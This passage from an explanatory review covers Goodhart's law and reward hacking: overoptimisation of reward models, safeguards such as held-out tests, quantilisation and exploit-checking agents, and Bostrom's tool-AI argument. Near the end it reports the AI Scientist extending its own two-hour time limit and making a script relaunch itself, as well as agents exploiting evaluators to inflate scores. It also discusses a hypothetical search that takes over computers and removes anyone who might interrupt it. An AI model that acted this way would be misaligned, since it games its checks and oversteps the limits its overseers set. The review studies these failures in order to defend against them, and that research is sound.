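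Here the curse is no reason to search less. The best of ten candidates has an average true value of 1.09, compared with 2.29 for the best of 1,000 and 3.44 for the best of a million. The score exaggerates the progress, but the progress is real. More generally, if G and X are independent and normal with means of 0, then

average G, given a score of f = f · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)).

If the errors are three times as spread out as the true values, only a tenth of a high score reflects true value. More search still finds better solutions, but very slowly.

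### When very large errors are common

The conclusion changes if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the true value is still normally distributed, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 candidates, while a true value above 10 occurs about once in 10^23. Nearly every candidate that scores above 10 therefore does so mainly because of its error.

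If the errors are normal instead, one very large value is far less likely than two moderate ones, so a score of 10 most likely comes from a true value of 5 and an error of 5. With the heavy-tailed error, selecting for higher scores raises the average true value at first and then lowers it toward zero. The average is about 1.3 for candidates that score above 3, 0.3 for those above 10, and 0.03 for those above 100.

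In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a search that accepts any candidate scoring above a threshold. They proved that if the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a light enough tail, the average true value of accepted candidates rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided that true values have no upper bound. They also proved that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, this average falls back to that of an unselected candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal can even be negatively correlated among the top scorers, which is called the strong form of Goodhart's law.

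Software faults can easily produce errors of this kind, such as calculating an infinitely low energy for overlapping carbon atoms. A candidate that doesn't exploit the error can't match that score.

Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The evaluator adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of mediocre candidates, those with true values between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a score of 8 is much more likely to come from a mediocre candidate with a large positive error than from a candidate worth 8. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected candidates falls to zero.

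### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

These examples fail for different reasons. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four kinds. The table's height examples come from Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which uses height as a proxy for basketball skill.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example with height | Example from evolutionary search |
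|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection favours error as well as the goal | A random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is shorter | Probes for cyberattack requests that won through lucky training runs |
| Extremal | The proxy's link to the goal breaks at extreme values | The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk | Carbon atoms placed closer together than the energy formula allows for |
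| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the goal | Someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller | The GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files |
| Adversarial | Another agent with its own goals exploits the choice of measure | Aspiring players lie about their height | None in the strict sense, since candidates usually have no goals |

The regressional kind is the optimiser's curse, and Garrabrant considers it by far the most benign, though also the hardest to avoid. The heavy-tailed example is also regressional, since its error is pure noise. So even this kind is benign only when large errors are rare, as they are with the normal noise in Manheim and Garrabrant's model.

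Extremal effects arise either because designers fitted a simple rule to ordinary cases and left out terms that become important elsewhere, or because the system itself changes at some boundary, as the faulty knapsack does at a weight of 16. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example in which the goal and the proxy are positively correlated normal variables, but only points within a distance r of the origin are possible. At first, drawing more points and keeping the one with the highest proxy finds better values of both. With enough draws, however, the correlation stops mattering, because the search approaches the point on the boundary where the proxy reaches its maximum of r and the goal is 0. *Embedded Agency* adds that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they can involve a sharp change in behaviour.

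The categories can overlap. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the original law does not seem to have been about regressional effects. For a designer, the useful distinction is whether repeating a test would reveal the error. A solution that scored well by luck will usually score lower on a second test, but the faulty knapsack program will score the full set at 43 every time.

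### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

A proxy would be completely safe if raising it could never lower the true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a definition for reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

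where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under each function. If no such pair exists, the functions are *unhackable*. They may disagree about ties, but they never rank two policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true objective gives 1 point for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

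The first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half of the time and never cleans anything else. It earns 0.5 points from both the proxy and the true reward. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. It earns 0.4 points from the proxy but 1.4 from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives all policies the same value.

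The result is less restrictive for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the theorem, under which every true reward on a finite set, apart from a degenerate case, has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. A search over bit strings also has a finite set of candidates. In the knapsack problem, for instance, a score of 1 for every set that fits and is worth at least 20, and 0 for all others, is unhackable. But it is nearly useless for guiding a search, because a set worth 19 and an empty knapsack both score 0.

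The definition is deliberately strict, so a single badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if no search would ever find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical standard that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. If the base policy for the faulty knapsack is to pick a set at random, the search counts as reward hacking once it reaches six draws.

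### Goals that the score leaves out

Most of the flawed fitness functions in earlier sections left something out, such as the thickness of a lens or a hen's effect on her cage-mates. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed when such an omission must eventually do harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. A machine maximises a fixed proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

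If the process converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the four values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four values reach 5, for a total of 20. The system ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. The total rises at first because diversity and community well-being started with more than their share of resources.

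Under the main theorem, the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large when, roughly, gains in some attributes cannot make up for unlimited losses in another. Optimisation then ends below any given level of utility if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem does not apply if the attributes do not compete, if the search stops early, or if the designer revises the proxy along the way.

A small reward for the wrong thing can be as harmful as an omission. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a machine that has to pass through an intermediate stage to reach its goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the machine then has to spend about 1,000 steps in an ordinary state before it can try again, so it averages about 0.1 points per step. If the proxy is right everywhere else but mistakenly gives 5 points per step at the intermediate stage, a twentieth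 of the reward for the goal, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there for ever.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives the minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that a designer's proxy must contain for a fully capable optimiser to perform acceptably. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, an acceptable average reward is 0.5, and optimising an unrelated objective would give about 0.01, including an allowance for its spread. If even a capable optimiser had at most a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, the proxy would need at least 2.3 billion bits.

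This bound assumes that knowing the reward for one outcome doesn't help predict the reward for any other, as in most of the problems that the No Free Lunch theorem averages over. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. They argue that the number can still be enormous in this case, depending on how well a proxy can generalise from one outcome to others.

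The same paper proves a more encouraging result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the best uninformed policy if something limits how hard the machine optimises. The theorem guarantees only that some such proxy and limit exist, so a designer has to find the limit for a particular proxy by measurement.

### Measuring where the true value peaks

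*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements, made with language models from the GPT-3 era. Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that learns to predict which of two responses people would choose, and then use its scores to improve a language model. The researchers needed a true value that they could look up easily, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices. For each prompt, they sampled n responses, kept the one with the highest proxy score and checked its gold score.

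They measured optimisation by how far the selected responses had moved from the language model's ordinary output. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for the best of n samples is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d = √KL, the average gain in gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. The gold score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly.

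In a hypothetical case where β is a fifth of α, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and disappears at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion samples. Best-of-n selection is a gentle form of optimisation because the distance grows only with the logarithm of n.

Searches that build on their own results move much farther than best-of-n sampling for the same number of scorings. The one-parent algorithm solves the 100-bit OneMax problem in about 1,250 scorings. Selecting the best of 1,250 random strings gives a KL divergence of about 6, while a search that always ends at the string of all 1s has a KL divergence of 100 ln 2, or about 69. The number of scorings is therefore a poor measure of how far a genetic algorithm has optimised its fitness function. Reinforcement learning also builds on earlier steps, and Gao and colleagues found a different curve for it, d(α − β ln d). For a given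 KL divergence, reinforcement learning both improved and overoptimised more slowly than best-of-n, so KL divergence is not a fair way to compare methods either.

Independent normal errors only slow the gold score's rise, so they cannot explain why it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Heavy-tailed errors could also cause a fall, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in two open reward models. One model's scores on 16,000 responses from a language model were roughly normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the errors depend on the true value, because the features that inflate a proxy's score also make a response worse.

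Later work found similar curves in training methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

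Gao and colleagues found that more training data led to better gold scores, but they found no clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and selected from n responses, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n. This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for a formula based on ln M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The slow growth is therefore more certain than its exact shape.

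An idealised model suggests why growth is slow. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, the gain from optimisation is at most

σ · √(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Either the amount of optimisation or the amount of data limits the gain. Once KL exceeds the logarithm in this formula, further optimisation cannot raise the bound and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. For best-of-n selection, the useful number of samples therefore grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows far more slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

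Aouad and colleagues could find each peak because they had the gold model. A designer who has only the proxy sees its score keep rising both before and after the peak. The researchers' experiments also don't account for differences between the gold model and real people, and they propose testing with human preferences next.

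## Which safeguards reduce exploitation, and what do they cost?

Some safeguards against exploits give the search better information about the goal, and others limit how far it can optimize the score. All of them have drawbacks, such as using more computing time, requiring tests on real equipment or rejecting good solutions with stricter rules.

### Noise in the simulator

If a simulated robot responds identically every time, a search can evolve behaviour that depends on this precision. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding noise to the simulation prevents this. They measured the noise in the sensors and motors of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot. They then evolved controllers in simulators with no noise, the measured amount or twice that amount, with five runs for each combination of noise level and task. After copying the controllers to the real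 robot, they scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of 10.

| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking a light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

One controller from the noise-free simulator circled the room by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns varied, and it hit obstacles because the controller ignored one side. A light-seeking controller evolved with too much simulated noise drove forward only when noise happened to raise the readings of two sensors together, so the real robot mostly jittered from side to side.

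The scores are the researchers' own judgments of a few runs, but these two controllers show that a search can exploit too little noise or too much. Noise can also be useful in itself. Anil Seth found that high noise in a Khepera simulator led to more complex behaviour and could speed up evolution.

### Minimal simulations

The light-seeking controller could rely on the extra noise because it was there in every trial. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed changing the simulator from one trial to the next. Jakobi slightly varied the features that represent things the controller should use, such as how the wheels respond to the motors, so that controllers had to tolerate errors in the simulation. Other features are arbitrary choices the simulator needs in order to run, and Jakobi varied these so much that a controller could reliably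 do well only by ignoring them.

This works because each candidate's score is an average over several trials. Suppose an exploit scores 1 when an arbitrary feature suits it, which is half the time, and 0 otherwise. A controller that ignores the feature always scores 0.7. In a single trial, the exploit has a 50% chance of scoring higher than the controller. Over ten trials, its average is higher only if the feature suits it in at least eight, which has a probability of about 5%. Running ten trials per candidate takes ten times as much simulation as running one.

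In one of Jakobi's experiments, a Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator had about 300 lines of code and did not represent the junction. When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the simulator moved it to the middle of a second one, facing a wall. A real robot would have an opening behind it, but the simulated robot had another wall. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that part of the wall change unpredictably between trials. The corridors also varied in width, from 13 to 23 centimetres. Jakobi reports that the evolved controllers behaved very robustly on the real robot.

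This works only if the designer finds every arbitrary feature, and Jakobi warns that some are hard to spot. If the variation is too great, no reliable controller evolves. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to vary, so the technique often takes a lot of trial and error. They think it is especially hard to apply to legged robots, although Jakobi later used it to evolve a walking controller for a robot with sixteen motors.

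### A controller evolved inside a model of Doom

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) used a neural network instead of hand-written code to simulate part of the video game Doom. In this part, monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the network to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. They then used CMA-ES to evolve a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this simulator.

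In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the model's monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks did not work in the real game. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber think made such flaws easier to exploit.

To counter this, they raised the temperature, a setting that makes the model's predictions more random. They evolved a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

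| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the player did. At 1.15, the controller beat the best score on a public leaderboard, which was 820. At 1.30, the model was so difficult that the controller learned less, although its results in the real game varied less between attempts.

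Randomness reduced the exploitation, but Ha and Schmidhuber could find the right amount only by testing in the real game. The score in the model fell with every increase in temperature, so it could not be used to identify 1.15 as the best setting.

*Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) describes a follow-up in which random parts of the learned model's network switch off, so the model itself changes. Each controller plays many versions of the game, and an exploit that works in only a few of them adds little to its score. Every 25 generations, the best controller also plays a large number of extra episodes. After 2,000 generations, the controller with the best average on these episodes is used in the real game. Choosing by this average reduces the advantage of controllers that were just lucky.

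### Testing a few candidates on the real robot

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux used a small number of real tests to learn where a simulator is wrong. Their four-legged robot had eight motors, but only two numbers determined its gait, and the score was the distance it covered in ten seconds. The best gaits from ten ordinary runs averaged 1,294 millimetres in the simulator but 411 on the robot. They then tested 5,500 gaits on the robot and another 5,500 in simulation to map the difference. The simulated scores had four main peaks, while the real scores seemed to have only one. But many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both, so the simulator was accurate for some of the good solutions.

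Their *transferability approach* tries to keep the search among such gaits. A simple statistical model predicts how far a gait's path on the real robot will differ from its simulated path, using the simulated distance, the robot's average height and its final heading. The search then maximizes both simulated distance and predicted accuracy. Every 20 generations, the researchers pick the candidate that differs most from the others, test it on the robot and update the predictions. With a population of 40 and 200 generations, a run needs thousands of simulations but only about ten real tests.

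Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting the real distance directly would require learning the physics of a walking robot from a handful of trials. Recognising gaits that the simulator gets wrong can be much easier, since a simple rule such as "very fast leg movements do not transfer" may be enough.

The resulting gaits performed almost equally well in the simulator and on the robot, and covered more ground on the robot than gaits from any other method tested, including evolving directly on the robot with 20 tests. However, they fell short of the best possible distance, about 1,500 millimetres. The best real gaits may depend on delicate movements that a simulator handles badly, and the method avoids these even if they would work. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* applies the same approach to a six-legged robot, which learned several hundred ways of walking in different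 directions using a few dozen short real tests.

### Held-out tests, constraints and proofs

A *held-out test* scores the final candidate on examples that the search never used. It can reveal that a program fits only the examples used to select it, but not a flaw that both sets of tests share. In the transaction-scheduling task, for example, a new batch of transactions would not have exposed the schedules that omitted most transactions. A held-out test also loses its value if designers repeatedly use it to choose between candidates, because it then becomes part of the selection.

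In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built this separation into a benchmark. In each run, one language model repeatedly rewrites a *harness*, the program that gives another language model its tools and organises its work. The rewriting model can request scores and feedback on 160 visible tasks. Another 448 tasks are used only to score the harness after it is frozen.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the held-out score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 of a harness designed by people. This is good evidence that the improvements were real. But for all nine models, the average of the best visible scores reached so far during a run was higher than the final held-out score, by between 0.3 and 7.8 points. Huang and colleagues had matched the two sets of tasks for difficulty, so some of the gap probably comes from selecting harnesses that suited the visible tasks or scored well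 on them by luck. Some may also arise because models often made their harness worse in later rounds, and the held-out score measures the last version. The drawback of this safeguard is that almost three quarters of the tasks could not guide the search.

*Re-execution* means running the winning candidate again. Doing this on a clean computer exposes lucky scores and damage left by another program, such as deleted answer files. A second evaluator, written independently, can catch some of the errors that re-execution misses, such as the false prices in Cloudcast.

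A *hard constraint* rejects a candidate outright, however high its score. Consider the leaky verifier that tested whether a function was negative only at multiples of 0.01. Suppose the designer knows that the function's slope is never steeper than L. No point is more than 0.005 from a tested one, so the function cannot be negative anywhere if every tested value is at least

0.005 · L.

This rule rejects −sin²(100πx), whose slope reaches 314, because its tested values are all zero and the rule requires them to be at least 1.57. But it also rejects the function x, which is never negative between 0 and 1, because its value at 0 is below the required 0.005. A constraint that is easy to check can therefore exclude valid solutions. A finer grid excludes fewer of them but takes longer to check.

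*Formal proof* establishes that a statement holds for every case it covers, instead of testing selected cases. A program called a proof checker verifies each logical step. The proof guarantees only the properties in the statement. A proof that a sorting program's output is always in ascending order would not rule out GenProg's empty list. A program proven to sort correctly could still be too slow to use on a long list, unless the statement also limits the running time. For a goal such as a comfortable walking gait, the main difficulty is writing a statement that captures it.

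### Inspecting candidates during the search

A final check comes too late if an exploit has already taken over the population. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that inspects candidates during the search. A coding agent writes each new program and an evaluator scores it. A second agent then reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper does not use suspected exploits as parents for new programs.

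The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the radii. Each condition had two runs of 40 million tokens. Without the second agent, programs written by the stronger of two language models scored above 10 billion. When included, the second agent flagged between 8% and 17% of the candidates.

For this task, a line of algebra works about as well. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, and for a given total area the radii add up to the most when they are all equal. The score therefore cannot exceed

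√(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

When the researchers discarded scores above 3 at the end of the unchecked runs, the best remaining score was 2.63599. The checked runs reached 2.63599 in one version of the system and 2.63110 in another. These best scores do not support Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion that checking helped the stronger model. The checks used part of the token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

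With the weaker model, the second agent flagged nothing, and the best scores were lower with checking than without it. Two runs are too few to rule out luck, however. Ishibashi and colleagues infer that more capable models produce more exploits. Their results fit this view, but they tested only two models on one problem and did not report how many flags were correct.

Inspecting the code should be more useful for exploits with believable scores. A program that falsely reported 2.7 would pass a check against the 2.88 limit, but someone reading its code might notice the error. But the inspector then becomes part of the evaluator, and selection will favour any exploits it misses.

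### Evaluators that change

An evaluator can also evolve. In the simplest arrangement, one population contains programs and the other contains tests, and a test scores well if many programs fail it. The tests then concentrate on the programs' current weaknesses, which avoids running thousands of easy cases. For sorting programs, this might find awkward lists that the designer forgot. It would not help if the check on the output were faulty, because the exploit would then pass on every input.

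Evolving evaluators are more attractive when the judge is a language model and no exact test exists. But candidates and judges can come to agree with each other while both move away from the goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, identifies this as one of the main causes of reward hacking, because the two sides often develop shared blind spots instead of removing them.

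Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, tried to prevent this drift with a fixed reference. Their system, a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine, evolves agents together with the evaluators that judge them. It divides the search into periods and uses a single evaluator throughout each one. It also tests possible replacements for that evaluator on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as mathematical proofs that people have graded. At the end of a period, a replacement takes over only if it does better than the current evaluator on those examples. If one does, the system discards every score that depended on the old evaluator.

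The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy instead of its raw success rate. After S correct judgments and F wrong ones, the estimate is a low percentile, such as the 5th, of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F). An evaluator with 9 correct judgments out of 10 gets about 0.64, while one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73, so a short lucky streak is not enough to win the comparison.

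On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the evolved coding agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a similar search with fixed evaluators. Because ordinary tests decided these results, they are strong evidence that an evolving code reviewer can help. The evidence is weaker where the judges are language models. Agents that wrote scientific papers raised their average acceptance rate from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the judges were four automatic reviewers, whose acceptance rates for the best writer ranged from 5% to 86%. In mathematics, the best evolved prover scored 4.33 out of 7, and a system designed by people scored 4.07. When Iacob and colleagues left out the grader that had evolved alongside the prover, the prover scored 4.03 and the system designed by people scored 4.08.

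The experiment also shows that correcting a judge can make it less accurate. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates, but it was less accurate than the lenient one on papers with known decisions. The correction penalises reviewers for accepting any paper in the collection, even a good one.

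The fixed examples limit drift only in the areas they cover. An evaluator can become more accurate at grading familiar proofs and still misjudge a new style of argument that the agents evolved because it scored well. To catch this, people would have to grade some of the agents' latest work and add it to the examples.

### Several objectives and early stopping

A search with several objectives can keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on every objective. In the transferability approach, a gait that was fast only because it exploited the simulator could not displace all others, because it would do badly on predicted accuracy.

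This protection depends on the objectives having different flaws. In the faulty knapsack from the previous section, the program records a weight of 16 as 0. Suppose the designer adds low weight as a second objective but uses the same faulty counter. The set without item C is worth 33 and weighs 16, so its recorded weight is 0. No valid set is worth more than 22, so this exploit beats every valid set on value and does at least as well on recorded weight. An independent weight measurement would expose it.

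*Early stopping* limits the search instead of improving the score. Since the score alone is not enough to decide when to stop, one option is to run a slower, more thorough test on the leading candidate every few generations and stop when its results get worse. This suits problems like those in Evo-Bench, where models found good designs early and later spoiled them. It gives little protection when an exploit appears almost immediately, as it did with Feldt's aircraft brakes. If the evaluator was accurate, stopping early loses real progress.

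### Quantilisation

AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation* as an alternative to choosing the highest-scoring candidate. The designer starts with a reasonably safe source of candidates, such as random gaits or the ordinary output of a language model. A quantiliser ranks these candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

If a fraction ε of the original candidates are exploits, the chance of picking one is at most

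ε / q.

Even if every exploit ranks in the top fraction, exploits can make up no more than ε/q of it. Likewise, the quantiliser's choice causes, on average, at most 1/q times as much harm as a candidate drawn from the original source. These limits hold even if the designer doesn't know which candidates are harmful or what is wrong with the score.

Suppose one candidate in a million is an exploit with an enormous score. A search that draws a million candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of choosing an exploit. A quantiliser with q set to 1% has at most a one in 10,000 chance, but it finds weaker solutions. In the earlier example with normally distributed true values and errors, the highest-scoring of a million candidates had an average true value of 3.44. A random choice from the top 1% averages about 1.88, a little over half as much.

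The guarantee depends on how safe the original source is. If one candidate in a million would cause a disaster, sampling from the top 1% could raise the risk to as much as one in 10,000, which may still be unacceptable. The method also cannot reach solutions that the source almost never produces. Among random 100-bit strings, the top 1% on OneMax contain about 63 ones on average, while a genetic algorithm soon reaches 100.

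Quantilisation's limit on exploits weakens each time it is applied, so using it in every generation would not combine the advantages of both. If an algorithm keeps and copies the top half of its candidates in each of 20 generations, the share of exploits can grow by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Mutation and crossover can also create exploits that were not in the original population, which the limit doesn't cover.

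### Valid solutions that stricter rules exclude

Dharna and colleagues say the general difficulty is aligning AI systems with human values without making them less creative. They think well-chosen objectives, rigorous verification and human judgment can direct the same search towards useful discoveries.

A rule is more likely to exclude useful solutions if it restricts how a result is reached rather than the result itself. A requirement to schedule all 300 transactions states part of the goal, so it excludes no valid schedule. But requiring a walking robot to keep at least one foot on the ground, which seems just as sensible, would have excluded the gait in which Cully's robot walked on its elbows. If Thompson had accepted only conventional digital designs, his circuit would have been easier to understand and move to other chips, but he would not have learned what the chip's analogue behaviour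 could do.

When designers cannot tell whether a strange candidate is an exploit or a discovery, they can keep it out of the parent pool and save it for an expert to examine. In one of Vesper's conditions, the second agent flagged an average of 26 of 338 candidates, few enough for an expert to read. Any candidate the expert finds valid can go back into the population.

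## What do these cases show about the risks of more capable AI?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used evolved circuits to argue that a very capable AI could be dangerous even if nobody gave it goals or let it act. He was answering a proposal to build such an AI as a tool, like a spreadsheet, instead of as an agent that pursues goals in the world.

### Can a search be dangerous without an agent?

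Holden Karnofsky argued for tool AI in a 2012 post, quoted in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a page for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains the calculation to a person, who can ignore it. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one. It may misinterpret a request and recommend a bad route, but it has no reason to trick anyone into taking it.

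Bostrom replies that a powerful tool could be dangerous because of how it finds its answers. When programmers don't know how to solve a problem, they can write a test for success and let a program search for something that passes. A powerful search may find a solution that passes in a way nobody intended. If that solution is a harmful plan, a person who follows it without noticing the problem does as much damage as a machine that carries it out. An advanced search might also plan its own work, including how to use its computers. The plan most likely to succeed could begin with taking over more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt the search.

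Bostrom's examples of strange solutions include Thompson's tone discriminator, Layzell's radio and an experiment with flour beetles. In the beetle experiment, biologists selected groups for small population size, and the populations shrank. The beetles had fewer offspring and developed more slowly, as one might hope, but they also ate one another more often.

These cases support the claim that a search without goals can find solutions its designers did not foresee. They provide no evidence about searches that plan their own work, because none of these did. Bostrom describes circuits that sensed whether an oscilloscope was monitoring them, which makes them sound more purposeful than they were. Bird and Layzell's circuits only needed the oscilloscope to complete an electrical path.

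Bostrom considered the searches of the time harmless because they were too weak to find a plan for taking over the world. Finding one would probably require a model of the world about as rich as a normal adult's, which no AI then had. This is less reassuring now that language models have broad knowledge of the world. Developers have also deliberately built agents, not just tools. The reading group had anticipated pressure to do so, because people may be slow and scarce compared with software.

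A mild version of Bostrom's second problem has already occurred. Dharna and colleagues describe the AI Scientist, which uses language models to run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Its designers gave each experiment a two-hour limit. When one experiment ran out of time, the system edited its code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it made a script launch itself repeatedly until it crashed.

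The reading group's page suggests removing one incentive for deception by scoring a plan on what would happen if someone followed it, instead of scoring a message on what would happen after someone read it. An effective plan that sounds terrible would then score higher than a less effective plan with a persuasive description. The user could still overlook a flaw in the plan, but hiding the flaw would not raise the plan's score.

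### From evolved circuits to other kinds of machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) raised a similar concern about ordinary machine learning. In one of its examples, a cleaning robot is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it could get the reward by disabling its own vision. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

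Krakovna and colleagues explain why better algorithms could make a small mistake in the objective more serious. A weak algorithm may find only ordinary solutions close to what the designer intended, while a stronger one may find an intricate solution that scores higher but is quite different. Designers therefore have to specify tasks more accurately as algorithms improve.

Many of the known exploits depend on simulator bugs, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designer, which can also happen in the real world. The designer of a traffic system, for example, might assume that the software that routes vehicles has no security holes. A deployed system may also be able to change the objective itself. If its task is to satisfy drivers, it could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

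An experiment on a fusion reactor shows how an omitted assumption can put real equipment at risk. Dharna and colleagues report that researchers used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold the reactor's plasma in place. The network kept the plasma stable by using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists feared that this could eventually break the machine and asked the team not to use the strategy again. The team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it successfully.

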